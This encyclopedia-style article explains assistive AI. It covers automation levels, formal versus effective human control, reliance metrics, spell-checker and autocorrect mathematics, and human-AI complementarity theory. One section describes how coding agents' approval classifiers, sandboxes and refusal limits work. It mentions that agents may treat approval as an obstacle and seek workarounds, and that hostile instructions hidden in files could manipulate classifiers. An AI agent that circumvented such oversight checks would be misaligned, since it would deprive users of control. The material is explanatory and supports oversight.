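# Assistive AI: tools that suggest and correct while a person decides

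## What assistive AI is and what it means to stay in control

Assistive AI is software that makes suggestions or corrections while a person keeps the right to decide. Examples include spell checkers, predictive keyboards, and programs that mark suspicious areas on a medical scan or write computer code. The name resembles "assistive technology", the usual term for equipment that helps people with disabilities, but assistive AI can serve any user.

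When someone types "recieve" in a letter, the word processor underlines it in red. The writer can click to replace it with "receive" or ignore the line. The suggestion is one word long, so a glance is enough to judge it, and a mistake does little harm. When a programmer types the name of a function that should count the working days between two dates, a coding assistant (a program that predicts code from the text around it) fills in twenty lines in grey, and one keystroke accepts them. The programmer is as free to refuse as the letter writer, but to decide well, has to read all twenty lines and check whether they handle public holidays.

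Some writers use the term more narrowly. Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making*, propose a system in which legally accountable boards oversee communities, and AI helps people judge how much to believe what they read. They would let a self-driving car decide when to brake if it had been tested and the public consented. They see a much weaker case for replacing a judge who has to weigh social values.

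### Origins

The idea of assistive AI dates from the early years of computing. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby treated problem solving as selection from a set of possible answers, and pointed out that a small selection can lead to a large one. For example, a caller deciding between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then looks up the number selects it from 50,000, a choice of 15.6 bits. Assistive tools mostly reverse this order, with the machine searching first and the person then making the one-bit choice to accept or reject the result.

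In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted people to set goals and evaluate results while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully but which left operators with the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart recommended computer programming as the first job to assist.

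### Levels of automation

The standard scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from undersea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator should share control of a remote underwater vehicle with a computer, and set out ten levels of automation. The levels below roughly follow the wording that became common after *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

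| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
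| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single number for a system's degree of automation proved too coarse, so Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages, each with its own degree of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A hospital might automate the analysis of scans almost completely but not automate the choice of treatment at all. The four stages help classify familiar tools as well as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps and may ask for approval along the way.

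| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | Reads the text | Flags unknown words | Lists a few replacements | Person picks one or none | 3–4 |
| Autocorrect | Reads each word | Estimates whether it is a slip | Picks one replacement | Replaces the word unless the user objects | 6–7 |
| Diagnostic aid | Takes in a scan | Marks or scores suspicious areas | May suggest a diagnosis | Clinician treats | Up to 4 |
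| Coding agent | Searches files, runs tests | Looks for the cause of a fault | Picks a repair | Edits files and runs commands, with or without asking | 5–8 |

The important step on the scale is from level 5 to level 6, where doing nothing starts to count as consent. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts. By that test, autocorrect is no longer assistive, though few phone owners would call it autonomous. It feels like an assistant because the user sees the change at once and can undo it in a second. If a coding agent at level 7 deletes a customer database, the user may have no such remedy, so how hard an action is to reverse matters as well as the level.

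How much a person approves at once also matters, and the level doesn't reflect it. An agent that asks once "apply these changes?" is at level 5 even if the changes affect forty files, the same level as the assistant with its twenty grey lines.

More recent scales describe the user's role instead of the machine's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for their expertise and preferences, according to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The term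 "assistive" fits the first two roles well and the consultant role less well. An approver still decides, but only about the steps that the agent's settings flag, and the 2025 paper lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at that level.

These labels do not carry over from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, and "consultant" means the AI in one of them and the user in another. A product also has no fixed level, since a programmer can take single-line suggestions from a tool and later hand it a whole task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates each of its five levels to a range on the older ten-level scale, which suits such tools better than a single point would.

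General-purpose assistants weaken the link between tool and level further. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a calculator computes but does not choose what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often produce the complete answer by itself. Someone can paste in the task and forward the reply, keeping the right to decide without deciding anything.

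### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control when they have the right and the technical means to reject or change what a system proposes. They have effective control when they also notice wrong proposals and reject or change them. A reject button establishes formal control, but an outsider can infer very little from it about effective control.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that self-control includes staying attentive and acting on one's own judgement. Formal control gives the person much of the causal power, but to meet the rest of the definition they need, in practice,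 information, competence, time and the willingness to object.

A diagnostic aid that displays only a risk score gives the clinician little to check. If it also marks the area of the scan that produced the score, the clinician can look there, but this information is of no use to someone who cannot read scans. The clinician also needs time, which is easy to overlook because it depends on the workload and not on the software. An excellent radiologist with eight seconds per image is not exercising much control. Even a clinician with the information, skill and time may be unwilling to overrule the software. A junior doctor who has to justify in writing every departure from its advice, but never has to justify following it, may see an error and let it through.

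The 2024 definition makes every condition necessary, so having more of one cannot make up for lacking another. How much of each a person needs varies with the setting, which the same paper allows for. For example, a person can check a spelling correction at a glance, but a drug dose needs much closer review.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, gives a similar list of requirements for large-scale risks: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. The means must be workable because an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and yet have no acceptable way of running its services afterwards.

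A person can keep effective control without approving everything by hand. The same analysis points to bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to reduce the supervisor's work. A programmer who confines an agent to a copy of the code and reads the result carefully before adopting it may well have more control than one who clicks through two hundred requests for permission to act.

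### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure part of this by counting how often people rely on a system. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the difference because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and a user deals with them like this:

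| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right suggestions | 84 | 6 (underreliance) |
| 10 wrong suggestions | 7 (overreliance) | 3 |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the person detects. Here it is 3 in 10, assuming the user recognised every error they rejected. (Counting rejections can understate detection, because a person may detect an error and accept it anyway, as the junior doctor above does.) This user accepts 91 of the tool's 100 suggestions, and 90 of the 100 are right. Their reliance therefore looks well calibrated if judged by the acceptance rate alone, even though they accepted seven of the ten errors.

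A catch rate also means little without the top row. If the user repairs the three errors but replaces all six rejected good suggestions with bad work, they end up with 87 right answers, three fewer than if they had accepted everything. Peh and colleagues model checking with signal detection theory, a statistical method that measures separately how well someone tells right from wrong and how readily they reject suggestions. In its simplest form, a more suspicious user with the same discernment could catch seven of the ten errors but would also throw out about 29 of the 90 good suggestions. Telling people to be warier can therefore raise the catch rate without making them better at checking.

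The quality of the finished work is a poor guide to how much the person contributed. In Peh and colleagues' model of tests where AI is allowed, a person who cannot do the human part of a task simply submits the AI's answer. If the AI alone succeeds with probability *c*, and the person can do the human part with probability *F*, the chance of success is *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*. When *c* is 0.9, someone who contributes nothing succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and someone who can do the human part half the time succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

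Accepting one of the seven wrong suggestions is a commission error, a mistake made by following wrong advice. The table doesn't include omission errors, which are mistakes a person misses because the tool did not flag them. For example, a writer types "form" instead of "from", no red line appears, and the letter goes out with the mistake. Studies that score only visible suggestions leave these errors out. To count them, a researcher has to treat the missing red line as an output meaning "nothing wrong here" and include it among the wrong outputs when calculating the catch rate.

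Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, is harder to establish than any of these. It is one explanation of overreliance, but the table cannot confirm it. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and checking an answer takes an hour, accepting its one wrong answer may have been reasonable. To show a bias, researchers need a comparison, such as the same people's answers before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure that can provide such a comparison.

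All these measures require someone to know which suggestions were wrong, and not every kind of evidence about assistive AI provides that. In theoretical work, researchers can specify which suggestions are wrong. They can then calculate when complementarity is possible, meaning that person and system together do better than either alone, but real users may not meet their assumptions. In laboratory studies, experimenters plant the errors and can count exactly how many of them participants catch, but the participants are seldom people who do the job, and 20 of those 22 studies used novices. Field trials test the tool with working doctors or programmers, and random assignment shows whether it changed their results. These trials are less useful for explaining why, because often nobody has checked the individual suggestions. Usage records cover far more people than any trial and show what they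 accepted but, as with the 91 acceptances above, not how carefully they checked it. A court case or an accident report can show how a single wrong output got past each person who might have stopped it, but not how many other wrong outputs people caught.

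## How spell checkers, predictive text and coding assistants work

Spell checkers, phone keyboards, code completion and coding agents all use incomplete evidence to guess what a person wants. The guess may be one word or changes to forty files, and it may disappear or take effect if the person ignores it. The size of a guess and what happens when it is ignored largely determine how easily someone can catch a wrong one.

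### Spell checkers

A basic spell checker splits a text into words, looks up each one in a dictionary and underlines those it cannot find. It then suggests similar spellings from the dictionary. Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) described a simple way to find the intended word, assuming that the misspelling contains at most one error, which may be a wrong, missing or extra letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. In a test on garbled text, the method identified the right word for more than 95 per cent of such errors. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of letter substitutions, insertions, deletions and neighbouring-letter swaps needed to turn one into the other. "Recieve" is at distance 1 from "receive" because swapping the "i" and the "e" corrects it.

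A single edit can change a six-letter string such as "acress" in 343 ways: 6 remove a letter, 5 swap neighbouring letters, 150 replace a letter and 182 add one. Almost all produce nonsense, but the rest produce six English words: actress, across, acres, access, caress and cress. Edit distance does not distinguish between these words, because each is one edit away from "acress".

Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, used probabilities to rank such candidates. The noisy-channel method treats the typed string *x* as an intended word *w* that picked up an error on its way to the keyboard, much as a message does on a bad telephone line. The program looks for the word with the highest probability given what the person typed. By Bayes' rule,

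P(*w* given *x*) = P(*w*) × P(*x* given *w*) / P(*x*).

P(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and rank the words by P(*w*) × P(*x* given *w*). P(*w*) reflects how common the word is, and P(*x* given *w*) reflects how often people who mean *w* type *x*.

*Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the misspelling "acress" using word frequencies from a 404-million-word collection and error rates from the 1990 paper. The table adds together the two ways of reaching "acres", since the extra *s* could be either of the last two letters. The final column divides each product by the total to turn the scores into probabilities, as *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) did.

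| Candidate | Slip | P(*w*) | P(*x* given *w*) | Product × 10⁹ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | *e* typed for *o* | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 | 37% |
| actress | *t* left out | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 | 35% |
| acres | *s* added | 0.0000318 | 0.0000663 | 2.1 | 28% |
| access | *r* typed for *c* | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 | under 1% |
| caress | *ca* swapped | 0.00000170 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 | under 1% |
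| cress | *a* added | 0.000000544 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 | under 1% |

"Across" and "actress" almost tie as corrections for "acress". "Across" is about 13 times as common, but leaving out a *t* after a *c* is about 13 times as likely as typing *e* for *o*. "Across" wins narrowly, although the writer meant "actress" in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". The two candidates are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" is about 170 times as likely to follow "actress" as "across". When the spell checker uses these probabilities from neighbouring words instead of plain word frequencies, "actress" wins by about 2,000 to 1.

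People also need context to choose the right correction. When Church and Gale asked human judges to pick one using only the information the program had, the judges were extremely reluctant to choose, but they were much more comfortable when they could see a line or two of the surrounding text. A writer picking from a spell checker's list always has that text, which is one reason even a crude list can be useful.

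Dictionary lookup misses an error if the result is a real word. In "the product role-out starts on Monday", a checker that splits words at hyphens finds both "role" and "out" in its dictionary and flags neither. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies suggesting that between 25 and 40 per cent of spelling errors are valid words, as in "about fifteen minuets". To catch them, a program has to treat every word as a possible mistake and compare the sentence with versions in which one word differs. "Roll" is one letter away from "role" and much more common before "out", so a program that considers context has a good chance of suggesting it.

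Such a program also has to account for the chance that the writer meant what they typed. Jurafsky and Martin calculate this for the phrase "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. If people mistype 1 word in 20, "the" scores 333 and "thew" scores 9, so the program proposes "the". If they mistype only 1 word in 1,000, and each kind of slip becomes rarer in proportion, "the" scores about 7 and "thew" about 10, so the program leaves the word alone. A checker that assumes frequent typos will therefore question more correctly typed words when a careful typist uses it.

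A correction can also make an error harder to notice. Igo's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* gives the example of "definantly", for which the only suggestion is "defiantly". That word is one change away, while the intended word, "definitely", is three. A writer who accepts the suggestion gets "Lincoln is defiantly the best president America ever had", with no red line to prompt a second look.

### Autocorrect and predictive text

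Predictive text suggests words before the user has finished typing them. It relies on a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next. The simplest models count how often one word follows others. If "see you" appears 1,000 times in a collection of messages and "tomorrow" follows it 200 times, the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.2. Newer keyboards use neural networks, which can use more of the sentence and handle phrases that were not in the training text. The keyboard typically shows the three most likely words above the keys and updates them with every letter. Users can easily ignore an unwanted suggestion, so the keyboard can show words that are probably wrong.

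Autocorrect combines next-word probabilities with a noisy-channel model. On a touchscreen, the model can use where the finger landed as well as which key it hit, so a tap on the border between *r* and *t* is only weak evidence for either letter.

Since autocorrect replaces a word without asking, it needs stronger evidence than a list of suggestions does. A program that always chose the likeliest word would keep replacing rare but correct words, especially names, with common ones. Careful systems, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, change a word only if

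log P(*w* given *x*) − log P(*x* given *x*) > θ.

P(*x* given *x*) is the probability that the person meant exactly what they typed, and θ is a threshold the designer sets. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so setting θ to log 50 means the replacement must be 50 times as probable as the original. In the example above, "the" was about 35 times as probable as "thew", so autocorrect would leave "thew" alone at that setting but change it if θ were log 20. Some systems, including one from Google, also leave numbers, punctuation and single letters unchanged.

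The right threshold for autocorrect depends on how much harm a wrong replacement does. Suppose a correct replacement saves the user one unit of effort and a wrong one adds *c* units. If the replacement is right with probability *p*, making it helps on average when *p* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is nine, the keyboard should replace a word only when the probability is above 90 per cent. The best candidate for "acress" reached only 37 per cent without context, so autocorrect should have left the word alone. A spell checker could still usefully list the top three candidates, which included "actress".

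Wrong replacements cause problems mainly because people miss them. Someone who looks at the keys while typing may not notice that a word has changed until after sending the message. On many phones, pressing backspace once restores the original word, but users will only do this if they notice the change.

### Code completion

Code completion extends next-word prediction to whole blocks of text. When the programmer pauses, the editor collects the text before and after the cursor, and often passages from related files, then trims it all to a length the model can process quickly. Developers train these models by cutting passages out of existing code and having the model restore them from the surrounding code. The model can then fill a gap in the middle of a file as well as continue from the end.

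The model generates its suggestion one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the result back into the model for the next step. This continues until the model reaches a natural break or a length limit.

The editor shows the result in grey at the cursor. The grey text is not yet part of the file, so it isn't saved, and it disappears if the programmer presses Escape or types something else. The Tab key usually inserts it, and many editors also let the programmer accept it a word or a line at a time. Accepting the code does not run it, and one undo command removes it.

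In the earlier example of the working-days function, a model can easily use the function's name and the surrounding lines to produce a loop that skips Saturdays and Sundays. But the company's list of public holidays may be in another file, which the model cannot use if the editor did not send it. The model may then ignore holidays or fill in a list from its training data, which could be for the wrong country. Either version looks finished, and the grey text does not show which files the model used. To find the fault, the programmer has to know that the company has its own list.

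Longer blocks of code are even harder to check. If each of twenty lines has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole block has only an 82 per cent chance of being right. This is only a rough guide, because errors in real code are not independent and one misunderstanding can spoil ten lines at once. A model's probabilities measure how well the code fits the patterns the model learned in training, not whether the code does what the programmer needs.

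### Coding agents

A coding agent can search for the holiday list. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests. Suppose the programmer types, "Delivery dates are wrong in December. Find out why and fix it." The harness sends this to the model with descriptions of the available tools, such as those for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model responds with a tool call, perhaps a search for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model uses them to choose its next call.

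After a few rounds the agent may have found the function and the holiday list, edited the code and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the conversation and the model tries another repair. The loop ends when the model responds with a report instead of another tool call. The programmer then gets a diff, which lists every line added or removed. It often comes as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code.

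Some agents can write a plan before they edit code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode for the agent Claude Code. In this mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue automatically. A plan is much quicker to check than the resulting code, but a good plan can still lead to bad edits.

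Before running a tool call, the harness can apply two kinds of control. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, for example by allowing changes only in the project folder and blocking internet access. An approval policy determines when the harness must stop and ask the user for permission. The two are independent, so approving a command lets it run but does not widen its access, as Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains. An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, whereas the operating system can enforce a sandbox without their attention. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex enforces sandbox limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

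### Approval settings in late 2026

By late 2026 Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex all offered a mode in which a second model handles most approvals. The tools differ in whether this mode is on by default and in what happens when the second model doesn't approve an action.

| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Automatic review | Manual approval | Sandbox, with the user approving requests to go beyond it |
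| Usually runs without review | Reading files and editing in the project folder | Read-only or sandboxed commands, and anything the user has pre-approved | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, without internet access |
| Automatic mode | Auto mode | Assisted permissions | Auto-review |
| If the second model objects | The agent looks for another way | The user decides | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
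| Mode with fewest checks | Bypass permissions | Allow all | Full access |

Claude Code changed the most during the year. In March, it still asked by default before running commands or modifying files, and users who had to approve so many requests stopped paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons: users approved nearly every prompt, and auto mode's automatic check caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that have turned on the settings for US health-privacy law.

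In auto mode, most actions other than reading files and editing the project go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. By default it blocks many actions, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. It generally allows the agent to push code (upload it) to the main branch of the project's shared repository. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and carries on, while the user gets a notification and can still approve the action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software goes back to asking the user.

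GitHub (2026) made Copilot's Assisted permissions generally available on October 26. In this mode, a model lets through the requests that it classifies as clearly safe, and the user has to approve the rest. If the model sorts requests well, users should see fewer prompts, and each should be more likely to deserve attention. Manual approval remains the default, though even in that mode not every command produces a prompt.

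Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default works freely inside the project folder but asks the user before editing files elsewhere or using the internet. If the user turns on Auto-review, a reviewer agent judges these requests instead. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that it separates the two jobs because an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

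When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the agent receives an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. The user then has to leave the auto-review mode or do the action by hand.

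The companies also give their reviewers different evidence. Codex's reviewer receives a condensed record of the conversation, including relevant tool output. Claude Code removes tool results from what it sends to its classifier, so that hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier probably has less information for judging actions whose danger depends on what a file contains.

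A user can restrict Claude Code in ordinary words, but this is less reliable than a setting. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and the message may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

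The same model in the same editor can start with different permissions. In VS Code, Anthropic's own extension starts Claude in auto mode, while the Claude sessions described in Microsoft's documentation start by asking before edits. Company administrators can also block Copilot's "Allow all" mode or turn off Assisted permissions.

The pull request gives a person another chance to check the code, since a colleague traditionally reads the diff before the code joins the shared version. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in September that lets an organisation allow Copilot to review and approve pull requests too. The feature is off by default. Without it, Copilot gives only an assessment, which does not count towards the approvals needed for a merge. If a team automates both kinds of approval and its merge rules permit it, code could go from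 a request to the shared version without anyone reading it.

### The four tools compared

| | Spell checker | Autocorrect and predictive text | Code completion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a suggestion | One word | A word or short phrase | Part of a line to dozens of lines | Any number of files, plus commands |
| If the user does nothing | The text stays as typed | Predictions disappear, but autocorrections stay | The grey text disappears | The agent waits at a prompt, or carries on in an automatic mode |
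| Effort of checking | A glance | A glance, if the user is looking at the text | Reading the code and knowing what it should do | Reading the diff, testing the result and finding out what the commands did |
| Undoing it | Change the word back | Usually one key press, until the message is sent | One undo command, until the code has run or others use it | Easy for files under version control, sometimes impossible for anything else |

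On the ten-level scale of automation, the August change moved Claude Code's default for many individual actions from about level 5 to about level 7, past the level where a tool gives the person a chance to object and treats no response as consent. Autocorrect is also past that level, but an agent makes far larger changes, many of which the person doesn't see.

The diff at the end shows the changed lines in the project's files, but not the messages an agent sent, the data it uploaded or the database rows it deleted. Reading it therefore does not fully replace checking along the way. Passing tests are useful evidence that the code works, though weaker if the agent wrote or edited the tests itself.

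Undoing an agent's work also takes preparation. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, and to save snapshots often so that they can go back in small steps. Work that isn't in a snapshot may be lost for good, so Claude Code checks for it before running a command that would discard it and passes what it finds to the classifier. Emailing a customer or publishing a password on a public site can't be undone this way, so a person who wants to prevent either has to act before the agent does.

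## Theory: when a person with an assistant does better than either alone

Whether a person's checking improves a system's work depends on how often the person corrects mistakes, how often they change right answers to wrong ones, and how reliable the system is on its own. Theorists have worked out when a person and a system can do better together than either alone, and have also asked when a machine has any reason to leave a decision to a person.

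### Joint accuracy

Suppose a system's suggestions are right with probability *p*. When a suggestion is right, the person ends up with a right answer with probability *a*, usually by accepting it. When it is wrong, the person repairs it with probability *c*. (Noticing the error is not enough here, because the replacement has to be right too.) The accuracy of the two together is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

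This is higher than *p*, the accuracy of the system alone, only if

*c*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is the person's repair rate (the share of wrong suggestions they fix) divided by their spoiling rate (the share of right suggestions they make wrong). The right side is the odds that a suggestion is right. At *p* = 0.90, the repair rate has to be more than 9 times the spoiling rate, and at *p* = 0.99, more than 99 times.

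Take a reviewer who repairs half of all wrong suggestions and spoils 3 per cent of right ones, a ratio of about 17:

| Per 1,000 suggestions | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 990 |
| Wrong ones repaired | 50 | 5 |
| Right ones spoiled | 27 | 30 |
| Right after review | 923 | 965 |
| Most the reviewer can spoil and still break even | 5.6% of right ones | 0.5% of right ones |

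The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns but adds 23 right answers in one and removes 25 in the other. When the system is right about 94 per cent of the time, the reviewer neither raises nor lowers the total number of right answers.

For complementarity, the pair must also do better than the person alone. If this reviewer would get 80 per cent right unaided, the pair beats both the reviewer and the system in the first column, but only the reviewer in the second. A hospital in the second case would see its results improve after buying the system, and might never learn that the system would have done even better without the review.

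The model holds *a* and *c* fixed, but someone who knows that a tool is right 99 times in 100 will probably overrule it less, which raises *a* and lowers *c*. The few errors a better system still makes may also be harder to spot. The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong suggestion that gets through does 20 times as much harm as a spoiled right one, the bar at *p* = 0.99 falls from 99 to about 5, and the same reviewer clears it easily.

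### The cost of checking

Checking takes time as well. If the person never spoils a right suggestion, a check pays when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × loss > cost of the check,

where the loss is the harm done by a wrong suggestion that gets through. Suppose such an error takes an hour to put right later, and a check repairs half the errors. At *p* = 0.90 a check is worth up to three minutes of the person's time. At *p* = 0.99 it is worth 18 seconds, which isn't long enough to read twenty lines of code properly. If the error would instead destroy 100 hours of work, a check is worth half an hour even at *p* = 0.99.

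Accepting a reliable tool's suggestions without checking them can save time when errors are minor, but the expected loss is high when a rare error does great harm. The tradeoff also depends on who bears each loss. For example, a radiologist spends the time on a check, but the patient bears most of the loss if the check is skipped.

Knowing where the errors are helps a great deal. Suppose all ten errors in the second column of the table fall among 100 suggestions about public holidays. If the reviewer checks only those 100, they fix five errors and spoil about three right answers, so the number of right answers rises from 990 to about 992. Reviewing everything reduced it to 965.

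### When complementarity is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, build a general theory from this point about where errors fall. They divide cases into types, called regimes. In each regime, the algorithm has an average loss *m* (its error, by whatever measure is used) and the unaided person has an average loss *h*. Neither has to identify a case's regime.

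Their results assume that the combined loss in a regime depends only on *m* and *h* and lies between them. It therefore equals *m* + *w*(*h* − *m*), where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much the final decision relies on the person. Complementarity means that the combined loss, averaged over all cases, is strictly lower than both the algorithm's average loss and the person's.

Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible in each of these situations:

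- Both losses are the same in every regime. The combined loss is then also the same everywhere, and it lies between the two averages, so it cannot be below the smaller one.
- One of the two is at least as good as the other in every regime. Leaning on the weaker one can then never help, and the best policy is to follow the stronger one throughout.
- The weight *w* never changes. A doctor who always goes 30 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's answer ends up with a weighted average of the two average losses, which again cannot be below the smaller one.
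- The combined loss is a convex function of *m* and *h*. Convexity means that averaging the inputs first never gives a higher result than averaging the outputs. The average combined loss is therefore at least as high as the combined loss at the two averages, which is at least the smaller average. One example is a person who always ends up with the worse of the two answers.

When the algorithm is better on average, complementarity occurs exactly when the average of *w*(*h* − *m*) is negative. The person has to be better than the algorithm in some cases, and the decision has to rely on the person mainly in those cases. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In every row below, the doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2.

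| | Doctor's error (types 1, 2) | Algorithm's error (types 1, 2) | Weight on doctor (types 1, 2) | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the algorithm in the wrong cases | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Doctor relies on it mostly in the right cases | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same reliance, larger differences in skill | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
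| Same reliance, type 1 harder for both | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the doctor shifts weight toward the better predictor for each type but still fails to beat the algorithm, because their advantage on type 2 is too small to offset the error they add by giving their own judgment some weight on type 1. If they had followed whichever was better each time, the error would have been about 0.43. The last row shows that the doctor and the algorithm can both do worse on the same patients and still achieve complementarity, as long as the gap between their errors varies enough.

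Complementarity can be unfair, because at least one type of patient does no better with the combined system than with the doctor alone. If every type did better, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, which would rule out complementarity. A type that doesn't gain may well do worse, as in the third row, where the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to age groups or ethnic groups, a hospital could lower its average error by making care worse for one of them.

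### Combining two forecasts

The assumption that the combined loss lies between the two separate losses suits a person who chooses between two answers, but it fits less well when the person can average them. Suppose the true grade is 3, the doctor gives 4 and the algorithm gives 2. Each is off by one grade, but the average is right. Because opposite errors cancel, the pair can do better than either member alone, even on a single type of case.

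How much the errors cancel depends on their correlation, ρ. For two unbiased forecasts with the same error variance, taking a simple average multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 2 per cent if ρ = 0.96, because the two forecasts then have nearly the same errors.

Suppose the better forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of *s*, the worse one has *S*, and their errors have correlation ρ. Some weighted average of the two, with positive weight on each, is more accurate than either alone whenever ρ < *s*/*S*. If all the weight is on the better forecast, moving a small share *ε* to the worse one changes the error variance by about 2*ε*(ρ*sS* − *s*²), which is negative exactly when ρ < *s*/*S*. With typical errors of 2 and 3 points, including the worse forecast helps as long as the correlation is below about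 0.67.

Choosing the weights requires knowing how good each forecast is, and people often don't know this about an AI model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a decision maker who knows their own accuracy but not how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. They also know how their forecasts relate to the AI's, because they can easily get forecasts from the model. They want a rule that sometimes does better than ignoring the AI and never does worse, however accurate the AI is. This goal is easier to meet than complementarity, because the pair has to beat only the person, not the AI as well.

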